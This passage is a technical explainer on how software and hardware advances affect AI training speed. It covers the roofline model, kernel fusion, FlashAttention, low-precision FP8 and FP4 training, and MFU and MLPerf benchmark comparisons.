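Even a chip working alone can spend much of its time idle, because its arithmetic units process numbers faster than its memory can deliver them. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over a 20-year period the peak speed of server chips tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second, grew only 1.6-fold every two years. At those rates, peak speed grew about 60,000-fold over the 20 years and bandwidth about 100-fold. From NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, two generations later, 16-bit arithmetic became about seven times as fast, while memory bandwidth grew about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

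Chip designers partly chose this imbalance. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo et al. (2026) found that the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth rose by 21.8% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, but by only 7.3% a year for 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training does not.

### The roofline model

The roofline model estimates the highest speed an operation can reach on a given chip. It requires one fact about the operation, its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

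attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so an operation must perform at least about 295 FLOP per byte of memory traffic to reach the peak. An operation that performs fewer is memory-bound, meaning faster arithmetic units would not speed it up, while one that performs more is compute-bound.

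Adding two arrays of BF16 numbers is heavily memory-bound. For each result, the chip reads two 2-byte numbers, writes one and does one addition, which is one FLOP per 6 bytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, the chip can do at most 0.56 trillion FLOP/s, less than 0.1% of its peak. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes 2n³ FLOP but moves only 6n² bytes, provided the chip reads each number from memory once and reuses it. The intensity is n/3 FLOP per byte, which passes 295 when n is about 885. Language models multiply matrices with thousands of rows and columns, so their main operations in training can come close to the peak.

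*Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (Horace He, 2022) shows when an A100 goes from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic. The test kernel reads an array, multiplies every number by 2 a chosen number of times, and writes the result. The running time hardly increased until the kernel was doing 64 multiplications per number, because until then the chip was waiting for memory anyway. This is consistent with the roofline model, which predicts the change at 52 multiplications for this chip and number format.

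Operations that wait for memory do little of a model's arithmetic but take much of its time. In BERT, an early language model, everything other than matrix multiplication makes up 0.2% of the FLOP. According to figures that Horace He cites, normalisation runs at 1/250 of the speed of matrix multiplication, and elementwise operations, which treat each number separately, run at 1/700. At those speeds, the 0.2% takes at least half as long as all the matrix multiplication.

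### Kernel fusion

A chip also has a small amount of much faster memory next to its arithmetic units. The A100's main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Its on-chip memory holds about 20 megabytes but delivers roughly 19 terabytes per second (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *FlashAttention*). Kernel fusion saves time by keeping intermediate results on the chip.

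Suppose a model multiplies an array of a billion BF16 numbers by a constant, adds another constant and applies the GeLU function. The array takes 2 gigabytes. If each operation has its own kernel, each kernel reads 2 gigabytes and writes 2, so the three kernels move 12 gigabytes, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds on an H100. A fused kernel reads each number once, performs all three operations on it and writes the result. It does the same arithmetic but moves only 4 gigabytes, which reduces the minimum time to 1.2 milliseconds.

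Fusion is harder in training because the backward pass needs many of the intermediate results that fusion would avoid storing. Many developers already recompute these results to save memory. This can also save time, because repeating a few operations on the chip may be faster than reading their results from main memory.

### FlashAttention, step by step

Attention was harder to fuse. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of d numbers. It compares each token's query with all the keys, which produces one score per pair of tokens. Softmax then turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

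For a text of N tokens, each attention head computes N² scores. Standard attention writes these scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads those back too. With 8,192 tokens and a head dimension of 128, the scores of one head take 134 megabytes, while its queries take only 2. Softmax seems to require all of this storage, because no weight is final until the chip has processed every score in the row.

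FlashAttention avoids storing the scores in main memory. In the form that current versions use, it works like this:

1. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in on-chip memory, a technique known as tiling.
2. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, and computes their scores on the chip.
3. It adds the block's contribution to a running softmax. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, the sum of exponentials so far and a partial output.
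4. After the last block of keys, it divides the partial output by the sum and writes the result.

The running softmax subtracts the largest score from every score before taking exponentials, which prevents enormous numbers. When a later block contains a larger score, the kernel corrects the earlier results:

new sum = e^(old maximum − new maximum) × old sum + sum of e^(score − new maximum) over the new block

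Suppose the first block has scores of 2 and 1. The maximum is 2 and the sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second block has scores of 4 and 0, so the maximum rises to 4. Multiplying the old sum by e⁻² gives 0.185, and the new block adds e⁰ + e⁻⁴ = 1.018. The total is 1.203, the same as if the kernel had processed all four scores together. The kernel corrects the partial output by the same factor, e⁻².

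Standard attention reads the stored attention weights during the backward pass. FlashAttention stores only the outputs and the softmax statistics for each token, then recomputes the scores block by block. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on an A100 over a forward and a backward pass of a medium-sized GPT-2. In the first row of the table, M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory.

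| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Main-memory accesses grow in proportion to | Nd + N² | N²d²/M |
| Arithmetic, relative to standard attention | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Main-memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

The formulas roughly predict the measured saving. For long texts, the ratio between them is about d²/M. GPT-2 has d = 64, and 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory holds about 50,000 values, so FlashAttention should need about a twelfth of the traffic, and in practice it needed a ninth. Traffic still grows with the square of the text's length, and Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

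Earlier attempts to speed up attention mostly used approximations to reduce the arithmetic, but many ran no faster because memory was the bottleneck. FlashAttention is almost six times as fast despite doing 13% more arithmetic, so it would look like a step backwards if judged by FLOP count. It also made long texts much more practical. Storing the attention scores for one head would otherwise take 33 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, the length of Llama 3's longest training texts.

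### New versions for new chips

Each new generation of GPU has required a substantially new FlashAttention kernel.

| Version | Chip | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) doubled the speed of the original FlashAttention by dividing the work better among the chip's processing units. On the H100, however, it reached only 35% of peak speed and did not use the chip's ability to move data and multiply matrices while its other units do something else. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) overlapped the matrix multiplications with the softmax, which made attention 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2, but it does not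 run on the B200.

The B200 moved the bottleneck again. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) extended roofline analysis to the units inside the chip. The B200 multiplies matrices twice as fast as the H100 but computes no more exponentials per clock cycle. For a typical block, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so any part of the softmax that does not overlap with multiplication adds to the running time. On the H100, the same multiplications would take about 2,048 cycles, leaving plenty of time for the exponentials.

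FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary multiply-add units, using a cubic polynomial. The polynomial's relative error is at most 0.009%, far below the 0.4% that rounding to BF16 can introduce. The kernel also corrects the running softmax only when the maximum has risen enough to require a factor of more than 256. The final division still gives the right answer because the kernel tracks the scaling it has applied.

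In autumn 2026, Stashuk, Yu and Shah improved on this by an average of 7.3% over 24 test cases on the B200 (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*). In dense attention, where every token attends to every other, they replaced the running maximum with a constant, which removes the corrections. Language models mostly use causal attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With causal attention, the backward pass became 8.0% faster but the forward pass became 1.5% slower, so language models gain less than the average.

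In the best case, very little idle time is left. In one profile of the dense forward pass, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the remaining pauses would increase speed by only 3.7%. New hardware can also make software optimizations unnecessary. The B300 doubles the speed of the exponential unit, which removes much of the reason to approximate exponentials with a polynomial.

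### What compilers automate

Few researchers write kernels at this level. They use tools that make more or fewer of the decisions for them.

| Tool | What the programmer writes | What the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| XLA, torch.compile | Ordinary model code | Which operations to fuse, and the code for each kernel |
| Triton | What a kernel does to one block of data | How to spread the block over the chip's threads and on-chip memory |
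| TLX, an extension of Triton | The above, plus which tasks overlap and where their data sits | The remaining details |
| CuTe DSL | Nearly everything, in Python | Translation into machine instructions |

Google's XLA and PyTorch's torch.compile are compilers that automatically handle simple fusions like the three operations above. The host who introduced Horace He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* said that torch.compile makes models two to four times as fast with one line of code. The figure comes from a spoken introduction rather than a benchmark, but it is plausible for models with many small memory-bound operations. A large model that already spends most of its time on matrix multiplication has less to gain.

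An ordinary fusing compiler would not discover FlashAttention, because the method requires rewriting the softmax as well as combining kernels. Expert scheduling still matters once the algorithm is widely known. Zadouri and colleagues found that the forward pass of FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version that used the B200's special instructions, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. They worked with NVIDIA's engineers to add their techniques to cuDNN, and newer versions are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

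Stashuk and colleagues wrote their faster kernel in TLX, so a Triton-based language can match the best code if it gives the programmer enough control. But the programmers still planned the overlapping tasks and the use of on-chip memory themselves. The compiler saved them some work without replacing their expertise. (AI systems have begun to write kernels too.)

Specialists can also fuse far more operations than compilers usually do. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes a single kernel that runs the entire forward pass of a model with about a billion parameters. The kernel used 78% of an H100's memory bandwidth and ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems. It was designed for one small model, and adapting it to another would take more expert work.

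Better languages shorten that work. The forward kernel of FlashAttention-3, written in C++, took 55 seconds to compile. FlashAttention-4 uses CuTe DSL and cuts this to 2.5 seconds, so a programmer can test many more versions in a day. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, lets researchers describe a new variant of attention in Python and get a fast kernel for it. Without it, a promising variant might look too slow to pursue only because nobody had written a good kernel for it.

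### Taking the host processor off the critical path

An ordinary processor, called the host, normally launches the GPU's kernels. It runs the Python program and works out which kernel comes next. On small arrays, Horace He measured about 280,000 PyTorch operations per second, or 3.6 microseconds each. An A100 could perform over a billion FLOP in that time. PyTorch usually hides this delay by placing kernels in a queue before the GPU needs them, but if the kernels are short, the GPU empties the queue and waits for the host.

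CUDA graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's CUDA platform for programming its GPUs, remove most of the work of launching kernels one by one. The software records a sequence of kernel launches once, then replays it with a single command. Replaying works only if each step runs the same kernels on arrays of the same size at the same memory addresses.

Mixture-of-experts models violate that condition because the number of tokens for each expert changes at every step. The router computes those numbers on the GPU, and the host traditionally had to wait for them before it could launch the experts' kernels. In June 2026 NVIDIA described how it had captured entire training steps of such models in a graph without discarding any tokens. The new kernels read the array sizes from GPU memory, and the software manages a reserved area of memory without involving the host.

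These graphs and new fused kernels together made training more than 8% faster for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% faster for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. The smaller model may gain more because its kernels are shorter, so it loses a larger share of its time to launches. Graphs also help on large clusters, where one slow host can delay thousands of GPUs. But they take up memory, which can force developers to recompute more activations on chips with little to spare.

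### Training in 8 bits

When an operation is compute-bound and its kernel is already good, a narrower number format is one of the few ways left to speed it up on the same chip. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less space, so designers can fit more of them on a chip and get more multiplications per cycle. Halving the bits also lets memory deliver twice as many values per second, which helps keep the extra circuits supplied with data. Compared with BF16, the peak speed of NVIDIA's GB200 is twice as high in FP8 and four times as high in FP4.

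Narrow formats can represent very few values. The usual FP4 format has only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Software therefore divides a group of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding them, and multiplies by it afterwards. For example, dividing 0.30, 0.11, −0.02 and 0.05 by a factor of 0.05 gives 6, 2.2, −0.4 and 1, which round to 6, 2, −0.5 and 1. Multiplying by 0.05 then gives 0.30, 0.10, −0.025 and 0.05, which is fairly accurate. But if the group also contains 6.0, the factor has to be 1. Then 0.30 becomes 0.5 and the other three small numbers become 0. With smaller groups, such an outlier distorts fewer numbers.

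DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor when it trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used one factor for every 128 activation values and one for every 128-by-128 block of parameters. The company's H800 chips, a variant of the H100, kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products of FP8 numbers, which produced errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek's kernels moved the partial sums to more precise 32-bit units after every 128 products.

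DeepSeek ran the main matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention, normalisation, the expert router and the first and last layers in higher precision. It also sent tokens to their experts in FP8, which halved that traffic, and stored the optimiser's two running statistics in 2 bytes each instead of 4. Other methods save more memory. According to *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), FP8-LM needs 6 bytes per parameter instead of 16. That would reduce the memory for a GPT-3-sized model from 2.8 terabytes to about 1.05.

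DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss, which measures the error in predicting the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training, although NVIDIA's software had supported it for some time. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites DeepSeek's need for custom kernels as confirmation that previous FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. A format's peak speed is therefore only an upper limit until software makes training in it reliable. The B200 and related chips now apply scaling factors to small groups of numbers in hardware, as DeepSeek had asked chip makers to do.

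### Training in 4 bits

FP4 needs more protection. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, each group of 16 values shares an 8-bit scaling factor, and a more precise factor covers the whole table of numbers. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines the format with several other safeguards:

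- About 15% of the linear layers, the ones that multiply activations by parameters, stay in BF16. Most of these are near the end of the model.
- Gradients round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 in 80% of cases and 3 in 20%.
- A transformation mixes the values in each group to spread out outliers. Applying it to both matrices makes it cancel out in their product.
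- Parameters share scaling factors in square blocks, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.

NVIDIA used this recipe to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. For most of the run, its loss was less than 1% above that of an FP8 model, but the gap grew to slightly over 1.5% at the end. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 62.58% against 62.62% for FP8. The difference was larger in coding, with an average of 56.67% against 59.52%, though NVIDIA suspects noise in the tests.

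In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Some layers still had to stay in BF16, because training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in FP4.

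Their results also show that comparing FP4 recipes requires long training runs. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Measuring the error of individual operations cannot replace a long run. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), one variant of NVFP4 computed gradients more accurately than MXFP4 in all 288 comparisons, yet a model trained with it ended with a loss 2.24% above BF16, compared with 2.11% for the MXFP4 recipe. Across all the recipes in that paper, the gap to BF16 ranged from 0.87% to about 4%. These runs lasted 160 billion tokens, so the ranking may still change with longer training.

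Small differences in loss can take much more training to make up. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 paper, an 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was about 2.5% above BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5% above it with NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. FP4 has twice the peak speed of FP8, but the actual speed-up is much smaller. NVIDIA reports that training with NVFP4 was up to 1.4 times as fast as earlier FP8 training on the same type of system, which is the speed-up that would result if 57% of the work ran twice as fast and the rest did not change.

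If making up each percentage point of loss takes 36% more tokens, closing the 0.81% gap that Agrusa and colleagues achieved would take about 28% more, and a 1.4-fold speed-up would shrink to a net gain of about 9%. This estimate is rough and probably too pessimistic. It compares speed against FP8 but loss against BF16, and the 36% figure comes from one small model that had already trained on 125 tokens per parameter, a point where additional tokens bring little improvement. Developers can also reduce the gap in ways that need less compute than training on more tokens. NVIDIA found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 for the last phase of training reduced the gap, so most of the run could still use the faster format.

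## How much faster does training become when only the software changes?

Speeding up a single kernel rarely speeds up a whole training run by the same amount. If attention takes a fifth of each step, an attention kernel that runs twice as fast shortens the step by only 10%, and even that gain may disappear if the chip then spends longer waiting for the network. Measuring the combined effect of software changes requires training the same model on the same chips with old and new software.

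### One year of updates on the same H100s

Patel and Nishball (2025) made this comparison in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, written for SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. They trained a model of GPT-3's size and design on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software from 2024. Each run used batches of about 500,000 tokens.

| Number format | MFU, January 2024 | MFU, December 2024 |
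|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 34% | 54% |
| FP8 | 29.5% | 39.5% |

Training became 57% faster in BF16 and 34% faster in FP8. At $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of training on GPT-3's original 300 billion tokens in FP8 fell from $218,000 to $162,000. FP8 has a lower MFU because its peak throughput is twice as high, but it was still faster in December, at about 780 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip compared with 530 trillion for BF16. Patel and Nishball credit NVIDIA's engineers, who improved the fused kernels for matrix multiplication and produced a version of NCCL that uses fewer of each chip's processing units.

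Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, gained much less, becoming only slightly faster between November 2024 and April 2025. It needs no tensor or pipeline parallelism, so it benefits less from better communication between GPUs. By April the H100 had also been in mass deployment for 23 months, and NVIDIA's engineers had probably found most of the easy improvements.

These figures are close to a best case, because the benchmarks used NVIDIA's scripts on NVIDIA's own cluster. Llama 3 405B reached 54% MFU there on 2,304 H100s, while Meta got 41% in the main phase of its actual training run. Meta used about seven times as many GPUs and trained the model before the later updates existed. The same GPU can also perform differently in another company's data centre. Patel and Nishball found that an older type of H100 server at Google Cloud had an MFU 10% below average for models of about 70 billion parameters,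 and 15% to 20% below average for mixture-of-experts models.

### DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300

NVIDIA reports a quicker improvement on a newer chip, the GB300, which it connects in racks of 72. In three months of 2026, training DeepSeek-V3 went from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a gain of 27%, with no change to the silicon. NVIDIA lists the software changes behind its results at that time:

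| Change | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|
| CUDA graphs of the whole training step, and new fused kernels | More than 8% |
| Attention in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, instead of 16 bits | No figure |
| Faster routing and sending of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Moving tokens between chips while other computation continues | 8% |
| More even pipeline stages | 4% |

Some of these changes depended on others. Overlapping token transfers with computation had put a heavy load on the host processor. The CUDA graphs removed that load, so nearly all token traffic now overlaps with useful work. Pipeline balance matters more as kernels get faster, because the same uneven stage wastes a larger share of a shorter step.

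The four percentage gains compound to a factor of 1.27, which equals the whole improvement even before counting 8-bit attention. The gains probably overlap, or the version at the start of the three months already included some of the changes. The list is useful for seeing where the gains came from, but it doesn't reliably show how much each change would add on its own.

Two other frameworks improved far more on the same hardware. In July 2026 NVIDIA reported that its contributions had made DeepSeek-V3 training about six times as fast in TorchTitan, PyTorch's training system, and nearly ten times as fast in JAX. The JAX version finished at 1,025 trillion FLOP/s, so it must have started at little more than 100 trillion, about 2% of the chip's FP8 peak. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library, improved 1.5-fold over six months to reach its 1,648 trillion, so it started at about 1,100 trillion, slightly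 above where JAX finished.

TorchTitan's final speed is not public, but it cannot have exceeded Megatron Core's, which NVIDIA calls a world record. TorchTitan must therefore have started below about 275 trillion. Gains of this size come from bringing a neglected combination of framework, model and chip up to speeds already reached elsewhere, so they don't mean that the best available training became ten times as fast. They still matter a great deal to a team that depends on JAX, as the Marin project did when it had to write its own expert parallelism for GPUs.

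In all these cases, NVIDIA tested its own chips with its own software, and it has an interest in showing that customers' hardware keeps improving after they buy it. At least some of its benchmarks also simplify the task. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports results from runs that force the router to send the same number of tokens to every expert, which avoids the uneven loads of real training.

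### Separating new code from new chips

NVIDIA also describes its record as about three times the throughput "in a single generation", comparing 1,648 trillion FLOP/s on the GB300 with 606 trillion in an earlier test on its predecessor, the GB200. This makes the newer chip look far more important than it was. With the same model and similar software on both chips, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,048 trillion on the GB200 and 1,233 trillion on the GB300.

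The set-ups behind the later figures appear to match. All of them used 256 chips and Megatron Core. Dividing each speed by the number of tokens processed per second gives about 260 billion FLOP per token in every case, so NVIDIA counted the arithmetic in the same way and probably used texts of the same length. The 2.7-fold gain then splits into three parts:

| Comparison | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Gain | What changed |
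|---|---|---|---|
| Early GB200 to later GB200 | 606 to 1,048 | 1.73× | Software, perhaps also number format |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1,048 to 1,233 | 1.18× | Chip |
| GB300 to record GB300 | 1,233 to 1,648 | 1.34× | Software |

By this estimate, the new chip contributed 18% and software made training 2.3 times as fast. The first row is the least certain because NVIDIA doesn't state the number format or other settings of the run that reached 606 trillion. If that run used BF16, it should be compared with the 857 trillion that the GB200 later reached in BF16, and the rest of the first gain came from switching to FP8.

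The 18% may also be too low for today's software. The GB300 has enough memory to hold CUDA graphs of a whole training step without recomputing activations. The GB200 has less memory and might have gained less from the same update, in which case part of the last factor of 1.34 came from the chip and software together.

A real change of chip generation had a larger effect. With software that NVIDIA's engineers had tuned for both chips, the GB200 trained DeepSeek-V3 2.8 times as fast as the H100, which ran at 368 trillion FLOP/s. The GB200's peak speed is only about 2.5 times as high. It gained more than that because the 64 chips holding different experts fit in one rack, where fast links connect them, whereas the same group of H100s spans eight servers.

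### What MLPerf Training compares

MLPerf Training, the industry's standard benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, runs it. Entrants must stay close to a common model and method in the closed division but can change more in the open division. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* collects the entrants' own descriptions of their 2026 results.

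HPE, a server manufacturer, took 475 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack in the open division. It reduced the time to 158 minutes by cutting the number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises gradually, to 150, and then to 50 minutes by also using a smaller batch. The chips were the same, and HPE credits only the hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. Systems software did not contribute to this nearly tenfold gain in compute efficiency.

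The speedup also would not carry over to a full training run. MLPerf covers only a short stretch of training, so a long warm-up can take up much of the measured time. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 result took 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. Even at NVIDIA's record speed, those chips would process only about 6 billion tokens in that time, whereas DeepSeek trained the original on 14.8 trillion. HPE also had a weak starting point, because settings that suit a large cluster can be very inefficient on a single rack.

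The DeepSeek-V3 record also depends on the number of chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, submitted it along with results for smaller clusters:

| GB300 chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

Using four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast and took 46% more chip time, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear" scaling. A system can therefore set a record for training time while using its chips less efficiently than a slower system. MLPerf is useful for tracking software when two closed-division entries use the same kind and number of chips, but most publicised comparisons involve different chips or different numbers of them.

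AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, reports that its MI355X was competitive with NVIDIA's B200 in fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and in training Llama 3.1 8B. Its statement gives no times to support this, although ten partners also submitted results on AMD hardware, and theirs were within 6% of AMD's own on those two tests. AMD also cites a 3.5-fold gain "from its first MLPerf Training submission". The earlier result used an MI300X with 8-bit numbers and the later one used an MI355X with 4-bit numbers, so the figure combines the effects of a new chip, a narrower number format and newer software.

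AMD and NVIDIA can't be compared on the largest models, because only NVIDIA's platform had results on the two new mixture-of-experts tests. AMD's first multi-server training entry, which used 512 MI300X GPUs, was for an image generator. On this evidence, AMD may well be close to NVIDIA on small language models, but nobody has shown that its software can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 as efficiently as NVIDIA's.

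### MFU from GPT-3 to Beam

Published training runs cover a longer period, but their hardware varies. Google introduced model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and also calculated it for GPT-3.

| Run | Year | 16-bit peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | MFU | Useful trillion FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 125 | 21% | 26 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 275 | 46% | 127 |
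| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 989 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 989 | 41% | 401 |
| Beam | 2026 | 2,250 | 18% | 405 |

MFU doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM, then stopped rising. Beam's chips have more than twice the peak speed of Llama 3's, yet each chip did about the same amount of useful work per second. Since 2020, useful speed has grown about 16-fold and peak speed 18-fold, so this table alone shows no gain from software. But Byrnes points out that even keeping MFU level on new chips takes continual work.

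The DeepSeek-V3 figure is an estimate. DeepSeek's technical report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which is 1,543 tokens per second on each chip. At NVIDIA's figure of 260 billion FLOP per token, that is 401 trillion FLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, so its MFU was only 20% when measured against the FP8 peak. This was still an excellent result, because in NVIDIA's own test, published in 2026, an H100 processed only 1,412 tokens per second with the same model. That is 9% fewer than DeepSeek achieved more than a year earlier on H800s, which have slower links between chips.

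### Why MFU cannot reach 100%

A chip's published peak is based on full clock speed, which an H100 cannot sustain, as Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA show in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. The H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s requires a clock of 1,830 MHz. When they ran one large matrix multiplication continuously, power and heat limits held the average clock to 1,352 MHz, or 74% of that. Even perfect software would therefore have reached an MFU of only about 74% on this task.

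Power limits also show up in MLPerf. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, found that NVIDIA's GH200 took 30% to 35% longer than the H200, a GPU of the same generation, to complete the same fine-tuning task. The GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, and KRAI thinks this gap in power explains most of the difference.

Real training also includes work other than matrix multiplication. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B. If it ran at 74% of peak throughout and the rest of the time added no arithmetic that MFU counts, MFU would be 52%, close to the 54% that Patel and Nishball found. The two inputs come from different tests, so the agreement is partly luck. It still suggests that large dense models on the H100 have little left to gain unless engineers can overlap more of the other work with the multiplications. Overlapping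 all of it would make training at most 1.4 times as fast as it is at 54%.

Three developments keep pushing MFU down again.

New chips arrive before their software is ready. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200's 72-chip racks, because the software was immature and the links within the rack were unreliable. The early GB200 result of 606 trillion FLOP/s was 24% of the chip's BF16 peak, or 12% of its FP8 peak if the test used that format. Peak speed also tends to grow faster than memory bandwidth, so even finished software has to hide more time spent waiting for memory on each new chip.

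In a mixture-of-experts model, each chip does smaller multiplications and exchanges more data than in a dense model. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, ran at 320 trillion FLOP/s per chip on H100s in BF16, an MFU of 32%. The dense Llama 3 405B reached 54% on the same hardware and at the same precision. In DeepSeek-V3, matrix multiplication takes less than half the running time, and routing and rearranging tokens adds about 9% to the time of each layer even after optimisation. Developers accept the lower MFU because mixture-of-experts models need much less arithmetic for the same quality.

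Narrower number formats raise a chip's peak throughput more than they raise training speed. On the GB200, switching DeepSeek-V3 from BF16 to FP8 made training 22% faster but doubled the peak, so MFU fell from 34% to 21%. Pedersen and colleagues report that in a run on 6,144 GB200s, engineers looking for a fault temporarily switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats to BF16 alone. Training speed hardly changed, but MFU rose. A higher MFU is evidence of faster training only if the chip, model and number format are the same.

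### What ordinary training jobs achieve

Benchmarks and famous runs get far more tuning than most jobs do. Across a collection of NVIDIA's internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35% to 50% that the company considers healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data. Pedersen and colleagues studied 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025, and found a mean MFU of 25%, with large differences between jobs. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, and the largest, on 5,888 GPUs, averaged only 14%.

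If these clusters are typical, the gap between average and best practice is about twofold, which is more than the H100 gained from a year of software updates. Some of the gap is hard to avoid, since researchers try unusual designs for which nobody has written good kernels, and it makes no sense to spend a month tuning a job that runs for a day. But some of it is due to mistakes. In one case, a robotics team's shared code contained a debugging setting that made the GPUs check every exchange of data through the much slower host processors. Removing it raised utilisation 2.5-fold on 256 H100s.

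Reported MFU can be wrong. One job on 288 GPUs appeared to be among the most efficient in the fleet, at 54%, but counters inside the chips showed about 26%. The training framework calculated FLOP as if each expert worked on inputs of the model's full width, but the model first compressed them to a quarter of that width. This led to overcounting FLOP about threefold, and the corrected MFU was 18%. The remaining gap between 18% and 26% is less surprising because the counters also include recomputation. Published MFU figures for new model designs deserve some caution for the same reason, especially unusually high ones.

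### The nanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed record of progress on fixed hardware comes from a public contest, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Entrants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100s. The starting point was a 45-minute run of a 124-million-parameter model. Entrants can change the model, the learning method and the code, but not the stream of training data.

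METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records up to March 2026. By then, training took 1.43 minutes, which was 31 times as fast as the original run. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a new record of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the original.

Most of the speed-up came from better learning. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, to 3 minutes, and the number of training tokens had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the FLOP used by each record from 2024 to 2026 and finds that nearly all of the speed-up came from less arithmetic. Everything else, including better utilisation and narrower number formats, made training only about 1.1 times faster.

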